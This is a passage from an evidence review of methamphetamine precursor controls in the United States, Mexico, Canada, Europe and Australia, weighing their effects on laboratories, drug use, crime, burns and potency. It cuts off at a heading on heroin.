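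Later work answers some of the doubts about 1995. The price spike in California was over within four months, so it could easily disappear in quarterly national figures. Reuter and Caulkins had also assumed that the rules could not make a dose less harmful, so fewer admissions had to mean less use. But Cunningham's team reported that purity fell by 68 percentage points after the 1995 rule and by 29 after the 1997 one, so a dose contained much less methamphetamine. Weaker doses may explain why a national survey showed no drop in the number of new users. Use almost certainly fell as well in 1995, because arrestees tested positive much less often.

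The 1995 result therefore holds up well. The 1997 rule probably reduced harm in California, though by an uncertain amount. It had no measurable effect on treatment admissions in Texas, where few people were in treatment and Mexican supply continued. The cocaine crackdown may account for much of the apparent benefit in 1989.

### Mexico, 2005 to 2008

As production moved south, Mexico's controls became the important ones. In November 2005 Mexico began cutting pseudoephedrine imports to match lawful demand, and in February 2006 it restricted distribution. It required prescriptions from September 2007 and banned nearly all use in July 2008.

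In March 2007, the authorities shut down Unimed Pharm Chem de México, a company they suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally. They seized $207 million in cash from its owner, which DEA (2026) lists as a record seizure.

Cunningham's team found that this closure had a much larger effect than any of the rules. Methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas, compared with 12 and 11 per cent after the import cuts. The prescription rule had no measurable effect. After the ban, admissions fell by 15 per cent in Mexico but the American figures did not change, probably because many producers had already switched to a different precursor. The order of events may have mattered, because lawful imports were already shrinking when the company closed, which left less surplus for a competitor to divert.

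The average price of a pure gram of methamphetamine in the United States rose, as expected, from $141.72 to $194.25 between January and June 2007, according to DEA's *Methamphetamine Price/Purity Analysis of STRIDE Data* (2007), which used the agency's records of drug purchases. But cocaine, which needs no pseudoephedrine, became 24 per cent more expensive over the same six months, so some of the methamphetamine increase may have had a cause common to both drugs, such as pressure on smuggling routes.

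How long the benefit lasted is in dispute. The team's study of American users found that the number of people reporting use in the past year fell by 35 per cent and had only partly recovered by 2014. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States*, prices peaked in 2007 and then fell significantly in 2008 and 2009, while purity rose. If the drug was cheap and strong again by 2009, a shortage of pseudoephedrine can't explain why fewer people were using it in 2012. Either demand had fallen for some other reason or the survey was missing many of the heaviest users. The treatment figures, in which the effect lasted into 2008, fit the market data better.

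### Canada, 2003 and 2004

Before Canada had its own precursor controls, it was a source of pseudoephedrine for American methamphetamine laboratories. It imported 55 tonnes in 2000, and in one phase of Operation Mountain Express the DEA seized 16 tonnes crossing the border for illegal use, equal to 29 per cent of those imports. Canada then introduced the legislation American officials had hoped for. It regulated imports and exports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in January 2003, domestic distribution in July 2003, and essential chemicals such as toluene in January 2004.

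Harm did not fall. *Impact of Canadian federal methamphetamine precursor and essential chemical regulations* (Callaghan, Cunningham and colleagues, 2009) found that Canadian hospital admissions for methamphetamine did not change significantly after the first rule, rose 20 per cent after the second and rose 21 per cent after the third. They were still elevated when the data ended in 2005. Admissions for cocaine, opioids and alcohol did not change. The United States did not clearly benefit either, since methamphetamine purity there rose after the first two rules, which dealt with pseudoephedrine.

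Callaghan's team suggests that large, sophisticated producers replaced small ones and made a stronger drug. Giommoni cites other research that found growing numbers of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada between 1999 and 2009, which does not suggest that a few big organisations were taking over the market. Canadian use may have been growing for other reasons when the rules took effect, in which case the rules neither caused nor prevented the extra admissions.

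### Were the gains worth the cost?

Reuter and Caulkins also complained that nobody had weighed the benefits of the controls against their burdens. They argued that producers adapt while companies still have to keep records and patients still face restrictions, so a rule that is worthwhile at first can come to do more harm than good.

Two decades later, Blemings and Cunningham (Scott, not James) reached much the same view in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control* (2024). They judge that the controls were probably cost-effective at first, but that illegal producers adjusted while lawful buyers of cold medicine could not, which may have reduced the early gains. This applies less to the wholesale measures than to the later limits on shops, because closing a company that sells to traffickers has almost no effect on someone with a cold. Public spending on monitoring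 the wholesale trade was also modest. Correctional News puts the DEA's spending on tracking ephedrine and pseudoephedrine at $20 million a year, against $700 million for eradicating coca plants in South America.

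## Did limits on cold medicine sales reduce methamphetamine harm?

The wholesale rules of the 1990s did not cover pseudoephedrine in blister packs, so small American laboratories could still get it from ordinary shops. Between 2004 and 2006, state and federal laws limited those sales too. The laws closed roughly a third of the laboratories, which spared people living nearby from fires and toxic waste, but had no measurable effect on how much methamphetamine people used. Mexican producers probably replaced most of the lost supply.

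### What the laws required

American police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, a record, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Drug Control* (2013). An incident can be the discovery of a working laboratory, a dump site, or just chemicals or glassware. Most American laboratories are small and make less than two ounces (56 grams) of the drug.

Thirty-five states passed laws of their own. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, recorded when each state introduced four common requirements. All 35 limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the tablets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, which makes theft harder. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook, which makes it harder for one person to exceed the limit through repeat purchases. Most states chose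 the daily and 30-day limits that now apply nationally, though a few allowed only 7.5 grams in 30 days instead of 9.

The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 extended purchase limits to every state in April 2006, so nobody could avoid them any longer by driving to a state that had none. The act added identification, storage and logbook rules that September.

### Fewer laboratories

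Because the states started at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could use a difference-in-differences design. They took monthly figures for each state from January 2002 onwards and began with this model:

Y = βL + a + g

Y is an outcome in one state in one month, such as the number of laboratories police found. L is 0 before the state's first restriction and 1 afterwards, a is a constant for each state, and g is a constant for each month. β is the effect of the law. The g term removes changes that happened in all states at once. Laboratory numbers had begun to fall before most of the laws took effect, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have included that earlier decline in the estimated effect of the laws.

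Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced the number of laboratories found by 36 per cent, or about five a month in a state that had averaged 14. The number fell by 32 per cent for laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time and by 54 per cent for those that could make two to eight. It fell by 22 per cent for larger ones, which was not statistically significant. Weighting the laboratories by capacity, they estimate that domestic production fell by about a quarter.

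The number of working laboratories may have fallen further than the number found. Some police forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks, so they may have found a larger share of the laboratories that remained. If half of all laboratories closed and the chance of finding each remaining one rose by a tenth, the number found would fall by only 45 per cent.

In a 2011 study, one of the 26 that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, McBride's team attributed a 65 per cent reduction to the state and federal limits together. That estimate is probably too high, because the study used only three years of data from states that acted early and did less to separate the laws' effects from nationwide changes.

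### No measurable fall in use

Dobkin and colleagues measured consumption using positive drug tests among employees and hospital patients. Across states, both measures correlate strongly with survey estimates of methamphetamine use (0.89 and 0.85). Neither measure changed significantly after the laws, and neither did arrests for possession or sale. The average price was $49 a gram, and the estimated effect on it ranged from a rise of $2.89 to a fall of $1.83, depending on the model, but was never statistically significant. Purity, if anything, rose slightly.

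Several large retail chains planned to restrict sales nationwide from the summer of 2005, whether or not a state required it. That could have hidden the effect of laws passed later, but the results were much the same for the 22 states that had acted before the chains did.

The drug tests are weaker evidence of displacement than they look, because they might have shown no change even if nobody had replaced the lost supply. The DEA estimated that domestic laboratories below the largest size supplied 35 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004. Losing a quarter of that output would have cut the national supply by about 9 per cent. The workplace tests can rule out only a change of more than about 10 per cent in the rate of positive results, and a user who cuts back may well still test positive.

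Other signs suggest that somebody replaced the lost supply. Between 2004 and 2006, methamphetamine seizures at the southwest border rose by 19 per cent and laboratory seizures in Mexico by 35 per cent. WAMC's *Mexican 'Ice' Replaces Home-Cooked Meth in U.S* (2007) reported that police in Aurora, a Missouri town of 8,000, went from finding a laboratory a month to finding about one a year. The police chief's new problem was "ice", a crystallised form of the drug made mostly in large Mexican laboratories. But seizures also rise when policing increases, and Aurora is only one town, so this evidence doesn't show how much of the lost supply Mexican producers replaced.

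### How much did Mexican supply replace?

*Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets* (Freylejer and Orr, 2023) provides the most direct estimate. It fits an economic model of methamphetamine production to data on laboratory seizures and prices, then uses the model to estimate what would have happened if buyers could not have switched to imports. The laws raised domestic producers' costs by 114 to 190 per cent, but Mexican supply offset 62 to 83 per cent of the effect on price.

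If the laws would have raised the price by $30 a gram with imports unchanged, these estimates imply an actual rise of about $5 to $11. Dobkin and colleagues found a smaller change or none, but their method compares states with one another, so if Mexican traffickers raised prices everywhere at once, the g term would have absorbed the increase.

Giommoni and colleagues also report Freylejer and Orr's estimates that the import share rose from around 60 per cent to between 75 and 85 per cent in the areas closest to the Mexican border, and from 40 per cent to between 60 and 75 per cent in the areas farthest away. If total consumption did not change, domestic output must have fallen by between a third and nearly two thirds. That is more than the one-quarter fall in capacity, but both figures can be right, since a laboratory whose costs have doubled may stay open and make less.

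The laws reduced laboratory seizures most in the middle of the country. Freylejer and Orr regard this as a sign of import substitution, because regions differed in how easily they could switch to Mexican supply. But the laws may have had more effect there simply because small laboratories, which depended most on tablets from shops, were concentrated in the central states, according to GAO. The regional pattern is therefore only weak evidence of displacement, and the estimate of 62 to 83 per cent depends heavily on the model being right.

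The estimate is a share of a price effect, so it is not quite the same as the displacement share, which compares quantities. But if people cut their purchases roughly in proportion to a price rise, the displacement share was at least as high as the estimate, because imports that hold down the price also replace sales by domestic producers.

With a displacement share of 0.83, the laws would have increased total harm if a gram of imported methamphetamine did more than 1.2 times as much harm as a gram made at home. With a share of 0.62, the threshold is 1.6. An imported gram could conceivably have been that much more harmful to users, since Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market* reports that the Mexican drug was purer and cheaper. It was almost certainly not that much more harmful to everyone else in the United States, because it leaves no toxic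 waste in an American house. Some of that waste presumably moved to Mexico with the production, and none of these studies includes it.

### Buying in groups

The number of laboratory incidents fell until 2007 and then rose. GAO attributes the rise mainly to a new technique for making small batches and to "smurfing", in which an organiser recruits people to buy the legal amount at several shops and then pools the tablets. A limit on each buyer restricts total purchases only while organisers cannot recruit enough buyers.

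Mexico's own controls may have contributed to the American rebound. *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015) cites an official assessment that linked the rebound to Mexico's restrictions on pseudoephedrine imports in 2008 and 2009. If that is right, some production moved to Mexico when the United States tightened its rules, and some returned when Mexico did the same.

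Paper logbooks do not show a shop what a customer has bought elsewhere, so several states adopted electronic systems that link shops' records and block any sale that would take a buyer over the limit. The manufacturers of the medicines pay for the main interstate system. GAO found that electronic tracking helps to enforce the limits, and helps police to find laboratories and prosecute people, but had not reduced the number of laboratory incidents. The software can stop one person from buying too much, but it does not block twenty people who each buy a permitted amount.

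Evasion usually shows up in sales records, but group buying is hard to detect there because each purchase looks like it was made by someone with a cold. Investigators have to notice that the buyers are connected.

### Prescriptions in Oregon and Mississippi

A prescription rule makes group buying much harder because each buyer needs a doctor's consent. Oregon introduced one in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010. The table shows what James K. Cunningham's team estimated for both rules, as Giommoni and colleagues report it.

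| Rule | Change in laboratory seizures |
|---|---|
| Oregon, shop limits of 2001 and 2004 | None |
| Oregon, shop limits of 2005 | −47% |
| Oregon, prescriptions from 2006 | None |
| Mississippi, shop limits of 2005 | −63% |
| Mississippi, prescriptions from 2010 | −50% |

The timing of the decline in Oregon's laboratories does not support the view of police there that the prescription rule deserves much of the credit. Seizures had already fallen sharply after the 2005 shop limits, so there were few laboratories left to close. The prescription rule also took effect within four months of the federal act, which makes their effects hard to separate.

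Mississippi is a better test because its law came years later, when small laboratories were common again. Scott Cunningham and colleagues compared Mississippi with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other places chosen to match its record before the law. The average consisted almost entirely of Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri and Kentucky. Over two years, police found 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77 per cent fewer than the 3,403 estimated from the synthetic control. The researchers repeated the analysis for every other state as if it had passed the law, and none showed as large an effect.

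The 77 per cent estimate may still be too high. Tennessee borders Mississippi and makes up 29 per cent of the comparison. If some Mississippi producers moved to Tennessee, or went there to buy tablets and stayed, their laboratories would have raised the comparison figure and exaggerated the law's benefit. The 50 per cent estimate avoids that problem because it relies on Mississippi's own earlier trend, but it can't account for changes that affected all states. On either estimate, the law closed many laboratories.

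Scott Cunningham and colleagues found that Mississippi's limits had no effect on the price of methamphetamine per pure gram. They think this is because the small laboratories that use cold medicine make at most 200 doses a batch, while about 80 per cent of the methamphetamine Americans used came from Mexico. They had no usable data on how many people in Mississippi took the drug, but results from two other states do not suggest that use fell. Positive urine tests for methamphetamine rose by 14 to 19 per cent after Oklahoma's 2004 law, and Texas's 2005 law had no effect on treatment admissions.

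### The Czech Republic and Queensland

If retail limits fail in the United States because small laboratories supply so little of the market, they should work better where small laboratories supply most of it. Small "kitchen" laboratories dominated the Czech methamphetamine market, and in 2007 and 2008 they usually got their medicines from local pharmacies. The Czech government began tightening sales of these medicines in 2009.

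Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market and Public*, examined monthly arrests and hospital cases of non-fatal poisoning from 2004 to 2016. Because the rules came in gradually, they estimated the dates of any lasting shifts from the data instead of fixing a date in advance. They found no fall in either series after 2009. Arrests rose from early 2013 and poisonings from late that year. Producers had switched to medicines from other countries, mainly neighbouring ones, and organised groups with larger laboratories became more important. In 2017 the Czech Republic still accounted for 264 of the 300 methamphetamine laboratories reported in the European Union.

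So a small domestic market was not enough to make the limits work, because the tablets were easy to bring across a border. The evidence that the limits caused organised crime to grow is weaker. Arrests of foreigners for methamphetamine offences rose in June 2009, but the police data for 2009 were missing, so Petruželka and Barták used statistical estimates instead. Czech police also made drug markets a priority in 2013, which probably explains much of the later rise in arrests.

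In 2005, Queensland, Australia, began Project STOP, an electronic record of pseudoephedrine sales that linked pharmacies. Reporting became mandatory in June 2008. According to the studies that Giommoni and colleagues review, the rate of detected laboratories fell by 1.13 per 100,000 up to July 2008, then rose by 8.62 per 100,000 over the following year. Treatment admissions rose by about 33 in the month after the project began and by about 32 in the month when reporting became mandatory. Arrests for supplying methamphetamine also rose, while arrests for possession did not change.

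Researchers disagree about the effect on production. Petruželka and Barták cite one of the Australian studies as evidence that production fell, but Giommoni and colleagues report that the same study found no change in production arrests. The jump in detected laboratories after mid-2008 could mean that there were more laboratories or that police were using the new records to find them. None of the results suggests that fewer people used methamphetamine because of the project. The only lasting improvement in treatment admissions was small and followed a separate tightening of pseudoephedrine rules in January 2006.

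### Did crime rise or fall?

The American retail limits seem to have increased crime slightly for a few months. *Breaking the Crystal Methamphetamine Economy* (D'Este, 2021) found that property and violent crime rose by around 3 to 4 per cent for up to seven months, with stronger evidence in counties that previously had methamphetamine laboratories.

Earlier versions of this research came to the opposite conclusion. d'Este's preliminary draft, *Drugs and Crime in the US* (2015), reported that the same restrictions cut property and violent crime by 8 to 16 per cent. A later draft, *Breaking the Crystal Meth Economy*, put the fall at about 10 per cent. That draft compared counties using annual figures, which would blur a seven-month effect but should not turn a rise into a 10 per cent fall. It also argued that the laws had reduced methamphetamine use by about a third, based partly on a national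 fall in positive workplace tests. Dobkin and colleagues, who compared states with and without laws, found no such effect.

The published result deserves more weight than the drafts, but an estimate that changed sign between versions is weak evidence. The rise in theft has a plausible explanation. Many people who ran small laboratories were heavy users who made the drug for themselves and a few acquaintances. When they could no longer get tablets, they had to buy methamphetamine, and some probably stole to pay for it. This explains the rise in assaults less well.

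### The cost to people with colds

The clearest benefit of the retail limits is less damage from methamphetamine laboratories. Scott Cunningham and colleagues cite national estimates that in 2005 cleaning up laboratories cost $29 million, and burns, other injuries and deaths from laboratory accidents cost $32 million. Together these made up less than 0.3 per cent of methamphetamine's total cost to the country that year, which was about $23 billion.

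If the laws reduced that $61 million by 36 per cent, they saved $22 million a year. If the 2005 figures already reflected the whole reduction, the saving was about $34 million. That is 7 to 12 cents a year for each of nearly 300 million people. Most people don't buy the medicine every year, but a person with a cold who has to queue at the pharmacy counter, show identification and perhaps come back when the pharmacist is there could easily lose time worth more than that in one visit. The calculation also probably leaves out much of the harm to children living in contaminated homes, which may be larger than the other two items combined. The shop limits could pass or fail a cost-benefit test depending on the value placed on those children's health and on buyers' time, and nobody seems to have measured either well.

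Prescription rules cost lawful buyers more, because they may have to pay for a medical appointment. GAO lacked the data to calculate the total. It found that demand for pseudoephedrine products appeared to fall after the rules took effect, while doctors and pharmacists in Oregon and Mississippi reported no substantial increase in work. Some of the lost sales must have been to methamphetamine laboratories, but the two findings together suggest that many patients went without the medicine or took something else instead of seeing a doctor.

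The limits still burden lawful buyers, as Blemings and Cunningham point out, but the benefit depends on how many laboratories would exist without the limits. That number has probably shrunk. *Meth Precursor Chemicals from China* (2016), a report by the USCC, a congressional commission on relations with China, reported that Mexican organisations were making around 90 per cent of the methamphetamine used in the United States by 2016. The DEA recorded just 890 domestic incidents in 2019, and UNODC reports that the number of laboratories dismantled in the United States has continued to fall.

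The retail limits may partly explain these low numbers, but cheap Mexican methamphetamine would also have driven many small producers out of business. If competition from imports now keeps the laboratories closed, lifting the limits would bring few of them back, and the restrictions inconvenience people with colds for very little benefit. The restrictions still prevent fires and contamination if they are what keeps the laboratories closed. The best way to find out would be to track laboratory numbers in a state that relaxes its rules and compare them with numbers in similar states that do not.

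## Did drug makers turn to more dangerous methods?

One objection to chemical controls is that producers who lose a familiar chemical will turn to something worse. "Worse" could mean more danger to the people making the drug and anyone nearby, more danger in each dose, or more harm in total. One of these can rise while another falls, since a method that burns more producers may also make less of the drug.

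In the United States, small producers adopted a method that caused more burns per laboratory. Mexican producers switched to a chemical that weakened their methamphetamine, which took about five years to regain its strength. Homemade drugs in eastern Europe did more damage than heroin, but they were common there before international chemical controls existed. The case that any of these controls raised total harm is weak.

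### One-pot production and burns

Methamphetamine laboratories were already dangerous before the retail limits. *Injury associated with methamphetamine use*, a 2006 review, reports that one in five American laboratories was discovered because of an explosion. It also calls most research on production injuries descriptive or inferential.

Iowa restricted pseudoephedrine on 21 May 2005. Burke, Lewis and colleagues (2008), in *Pseudoephedrine legislation decreases methamphetamine laboratory-related burns*, compared burn patients from the rest of that year with those from the same months of 2004, and reported a "drastic decrease" in burns related to methamphetamine. Police seized 120 laboratories a month in 2004 and 20 a month in 2006. The study had no comparison state, and laboratory numbers were falling across the country, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the law. Dobkin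 and colleagues estimated that the average state law cut laboratories by 36 per cent, less than half of Iowa's 83 per cent fall.

From about 2008, methamphetamine producers took up "one-pot" or "shake and bake" production, making small batches in plastic bottles that often burst. Each batch needs little pseudoephedrine, which suits people who buy within the legal limits, so the limits probably helped the method spread. But *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* (Mars, Ondocsin and colleagues, 2024) also describes small-scale production as harder to detect, which would have appealed to producers under any rules.

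The best injury figures come from *Injuries from Methamphetamine-Related Chemical Incidents*, a report by Melnikova, Orr and colleagues for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. It examined 1,325 incidents in Louisiana, New York, Oregon, Utah and Wisconsin between 2001 and 2012. Of these, 87 injured a total of 162 people. The periods in the table differ in length, so the last two rows give yearly averages.

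| | 2001–2004 | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents with injuries | 4.8% | 5.0% | 10.1% |
| People injured | 57 | 44 | 61 |
| People with burns | 14 | 3 | 27 |
| People injured per year | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| People with burns per year | 3.5 | 1 | 5.4 |

Burns fell after the retail limits, then rose to about one and a half times their earlier rate. Slightly fewer people were injured each year than before, because fewer had breathing trouble or irritated skin. But the injuries had become more serious. Hospitals admitted 11 people in the first four years and 21 in the last five.

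The victims changed as well. Injuries to police officers fell from 20 in the first period to 11 in the last, and injuries to children fell from 15 to 3. None of the 44 people with burns were police officers, and 42 were members of the public, a group that includes the producers and the people they live with.

Some of the apparent increase in danger may come from changes in record-keeping. From 2010, a new reporting system left out incidents in homes unless they led to a public health measure such as an evacuation. In February 2011, federal money for cleaning up laboratories ran out for a time, and local governments left alone at least a third of the laboratories they knew about, according to an Associated Press report that Melnikova and colleagues cite. Both changes would remove mostly harmless incidents from the data, raising the share with injuries. They can't explain why the number of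 burns rose, since missing records could only lower it.

The five-state total also combines opposite trends. Incidents fell in Oregon after its prescription rule but rose in Louisiana after neighbouring Mississippi introduced one. Melnikova and colleagues take the rise in Louisiana as a sign that one state's rule can increase production in a neighbouring state. If so, some of the drop in Mississippi's laboratory numbers came from production moving to Louisiana.

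*Resurgence of methamphetamine related burns and injuries* (2013) compared 18 burn patients, most of whom had used the one-pot method, with 29 from an earlier study who had used an older method. The area burned and the overall severity of injury were not significantly greater in the newer group. But these patients needed more operations, stayed in hospital longer and had higher hospital charges. The researchers could not explain the extra surgery.

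With only 18 patients in one group and 29 in the other, the comparison would probably miss a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so the two kinds of burn may still have differed in severity. A burn unit also sees only people who have had an accident, and nobody knows how many batches ended without injury. Its records can therefore show how badly patients were hurt, but not how likely a batch is to go wrong.

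Batch size also affects how dangerous a method is. If a new method yields a tenth as much per batch and each batch is as likely to catch fire as before, making the same amount of the drug would cause ten times as many fires. One-pot production could therefore have been much more dangerous per gram even if each batch was no more dangerous.

### Mexico's move to P2P

After Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine, methamphetamine producers there switched to a different precursor, P2P (phenyl-2-propanone). The switch affected the drug's strength. Pseudoephedrine yields d-methamphetamine, a powerful stimulant, while early P2P production often gave a mixture of d-methamphetamine and its much weaker mirror-image form, l-methamphetamine.

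Purity is the share of a sample that is methamphetamine of either form, while potency depends on how much of that methamphetamine is the d-form. A sample could therefore be 95 per cent pure and still be weak if little of it was the d-form.

*Mexico's precursor chemical controls* (Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, 2013) tracked both forms of methamphetamine in samples that US authorities collected between January 2000 and April 2011. Samples with an unequal mixture of the two rose from about 4 per cent of the total before Mexico's controls to about 37 per cent in 2010. Samples of pure d-methamphetamine became much less common, then partly recovered in the western states but hardly at all in the central and southern ones. The numbers of heroin, cocaine and marijuana samples were mostly unaffected, so a general change in how the authorities collected drugs is unlikely to explain these shifts.

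Cunningham and colleagues infer that a sizeable part of the American supply became less harmful, since weaker drugs usually cause less dependence. This is plausible and fits the fall in treatment admissions after 2005. But the study didn't measure how much of the drug people used, and some may have taken more to compensate.

The improvement did not last. By 2010 most of the methamphetamine available in the United States came from P2P, and since 2011 both purity and potency have exceeded 90 per cent, according to Mars and colleagues. The recovery can't have been quite as sudden as these dates imply, because the figures come from different sets of samples. Some producers had probably learned to make the strong form while others were still selling mixtures.

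DEA's *CY 2024 Annual Methamphetamine Report* shows how complete the recovery has been. DEA chemists profiled 486 samples from seizures across the country and traced 97.9 per cent to P2P. Average purity was about 95 per cent, and the samples contained almost none of the weak form. The results for 706 samples in DEA's *CY 2023 Annual Methamphetamine Report* (2025) were nearly the same. DEA cautions that the samples do not represent all federal seizures, but the results are so one-sided that better sampling would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

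Users often get something weaker than these figures suggest. *Purity of consumer-level methamphetamine samples and methamphetamine-adulteration of other drugs* reports on samples that people in Los Angeles brought to a drug-checking service in 2023 and 2024. The 68 samples the laboratory measured averaged 58 per cent methamphetamine and ranged from 0.1 to 96 per cent. The laboratory counted only the drug, not the salt that makes it a crystal, so the average would be roughly 72 per cent on the DEA's scale. The wide range is itself dangerous, because buyers can't tell a weak bag from a strong one.

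### Lists against chemists

P2P is under international control, so producers look for ways to get it without buying it. They can start one step further back, with a pre-precursor, or order a designer precursor that no list covers yet. INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025) also describes "masked" precursors, which are controlled chemicals changed into another form that a producer can easily convert back.

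The control lists lag far behind the chemicals producers use. In the year to November 2024, governments used the INCB's alert system to report more than 500 incidents involving 147 chemicals, only 18 of which were under international control. This shows that producers have many alternatives, though a few controlled chemicals could still account for much of the total weight.

In March 2024 the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to list 16 closely related designer precursors for methamphetamine, amphetamine and MDMA (ecstasy) together. None had any known lawful use. The listing took effect on 3 December.

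Authorities in the European Union seized 64 tonnes of such chemicals in 2024, down from a peak of 178 tonnes in 2023. The European Union Drugs Agency's *Drug supply, production and precursors* (2026) attributes the fall to international listing. Most of the fall did come from the two chemical families that the March vote covered. But the listing was in force for less than a month of 2024, so suppliers must have abandoned the chemicals early, or national rules or some other cause must have contributed. The 2024 figure was still above the previous decade's average of about 54 tonnes a year.

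Drug production does not seem to have fallen with the seizures. European police dismantled 110 amphetamine laboratories in 2024, up from 93 in 2023, and 59 MDMA laboratories, up from 36. The numbers of methamphetamine laboratories (250 to 252) and dumping sites for production waste (236 to 237) barely changed. Better policing could explain the increases, and some producers may have been using up old stock. Still, a severe shortage of chemicals should have led to less dumped waste.

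New substitutes appeared quickly, so the listing delayed drug makers by perhaps a year. Preliminary figures for 2025 include two tonnes of new, uncontrolled alternatives in Spain alone.

Precursor controls probably make drug production more hazardous in one respect, because they lead producers to make precursors they would otherwise buy. This adds a stage of chemical processing, with its own fumes, fire risk and waste. In 2024 the Netherlands dismantled 27 laboratories that were making P2P and another 24 that were making the main precursor for MDMA. Few of these would have been needed if producers could simply buy the finished precursors.

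Worldwide figures are harder to interpret. According to UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, methamphetamine seizures tripled between 2014 and 2024, while reported seizures of its precursors fell by 85 per cent and the number of laboratories dismantled fell by 94 per cent. Producers could not have made far more methamphetamine with a seventh of the chemicals. UNODC attributes the discrepancy to production moving to larger laboratories and to countries with weaker controls, and to governments no longer counting storage and dumping sites as laboratories. Reporting is also incomplete. Only 115 of the 191 parties to the 1988 convention had sent the INCB their 2023 figures by November 2024, and just 52 governments reported any seizures of unlisted chemicals. Falling totals may therefore reflect a move to chemicals that few governments count.

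Producers also return to old chemicals. P2P and related chemicals became more common until 2021, but after some of them came under international control, producers in some countries went back to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which made up about two thirds of methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024. Producers in Afghanistan had relied on ephedra, a local plant that contains ephedrine, but more recently they also seem to have moved towards the manufactured chemicals. Controlling one source can make it harder to use without making the others less available.

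Governments are now trying to list chemicals faster and more broadly. EUDA (2026) reports that the EU brought nine more precursors under control from 18 September 2026, and the Home Office's *Circular 003/2026* (2026) sets out a wider list for Britain. The European Commission has also proposed a regulation that would make it easier to ban whole families of designer precursors, with an exception for research. Family bans should work better than single listings against chemicals with no lawful use, because drug makers could no longer escape the rule by slightly changing the molecule. They are much less suitable for pre-precursors that ordinary industry needs.

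### Homemade drugs in eastern Europe

The most alarming substitutes are drugs that people in Russia, Ukraine and neighbouring countries make at home and inject. *A scoping review of home-produced heroin and amphetamine-type stimulant substitutes* (Hearne, Grund and colleagues, 2016) links them to gangrene, organ damage and the spread of HIV. The best known is "krokodil", an opioid that users make from codeine tablets. Much of the damage comes from toxic by-products that they don't remove. A homemade stimulant common in Odessa can cause an irreversible condition resembling Parkinson's disease.

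Per dose, these drugs are clearly more dangerous than the ones they replace, but the history does not suggest that chemical controls created them. Home production began in the 1970s and early 1980s, when closed borders and a lack of money kept Western drugs out of the Soviet bloc. Students in Gdańsk were making a crude heroin from poppies, and a young man in Prague was making methamphetamine from cold medicine, several years before the 1988 convention introduced international precursor controls.

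Krokodil came later but followed the same pattern. It appeared in Russia in 2002 or 2003, when codeine medicines were sold without a prescription, and Russia did not ban such sales until June 2012. Easy access to codeine therefore helped the drug spread. Hearne and colleagues report that codeine then moved to the black market and remained available, but they give no figures for krokodil injuries before and after the ban, so its effect on injuries is unknown.

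Poverty and a shortage of heroin are better explanations. The review by Hearne and colleagues cites reports that link home production to reduced heroin supply in Russia, the Baltic states and Central Asia. In Greece, heroin users turned to cheap homemade methamphetamine during austerity. The evidence for both causes is weak, because the review draws partly on case studies and media accounts and does not grade their quality.

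Some users who could no longer find heroin injected a much more harmful drug instead of giving up opioids. Injectors in parts of the region make the same switch when poppies are out of season. A chemical control that cut the heroin supply could have a similar effect wherever pharmacies sold the ingredients for a cruder drug.

### Did total harm rise?

American deaths involving methamphetamine and similar stimulants rose every year from 2011 and reached 36,251 in 2023, according to DEA's *2025 National Drug Threat Assessment* (2025). In the year to October 2024 they fell to 30,023, 21 per cent fewer than in the year before. The rise began at about the time that P2P methamphetamine regained its strength, but the timing alone does not show that the controls that led producers to P2P caused the rise.

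Laboratory accidents were a tiny part of methamphetamine's cost to the country in 2005, so even a large increase in burns from one-pot production would barely change the total.

Potency does not convincingly explain the deaths either. Pseudoephedrine had always produced the strong form of the drug, so P2P producers who learned to make that form were only catching up. If Mexico had never restricted pseudoephedrine, users would presumably have had strong methamphetamine all along, even in the years when much of the supply was weak. Purity also stayed at about 95 per cent from 2022 to 2024, while deaths rose and then fell sharply.

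Opioids explain part of the rise in deaths. In September 2019 Mars and colleagues interviewed 30 people in Huntington, West Virginia, who injected heroin or fentanyl and also used methamphetamine. Of the 28 who could clearly recall the order in which they started, 25 began with opioid pills, moved on to heroin, often mixed with fentanyl, and then added methamphetamine. Other research they cite found that people combine the drugs to ease withdrawal or offset sedation. The sample was small and came mostly from one syringe exchange, but forensic laboratories nationwide now find fentanyl in about one in eight methamphetamine samples. Many of the people who died would have been at high risk whichever precursor the producer had used.

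The controls could still have raised total harm by leading Mexican producers to a method that let them make more methamphetamine. Mars and colleagues note that P2P suits large-scale production, and the number of methamphetamine samples seized in the United States rose by 75 per cent between 2014 and 2019. But the INCB also describes production in South-East Asia as industrial in scale, and seizures there suggest that producers mostly use ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Mexican organisations could probably have grown just as large using the old chemicals, and perhaps sooner, because they would not have spent years learning to make P2P methamphetamine as strong as their earlier product.

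## Did controls on heroin, cocaine and fentanyl chemicals last longer?

The effects of the best-documented cutoff of methamphetamine chemicals, in California in 1995, wore off within about 18 months. Studies of heroin and cocaine report effects lasting much longer, up to eight years in one case. American fentanyl deaths began falling in mid-2023, after a possible shortage of Chinese chemicals, and were still falling in 2025. So these declines lasted longer, but it is less certain that chemical controls caused them.

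### Heroin and acetic anhydride

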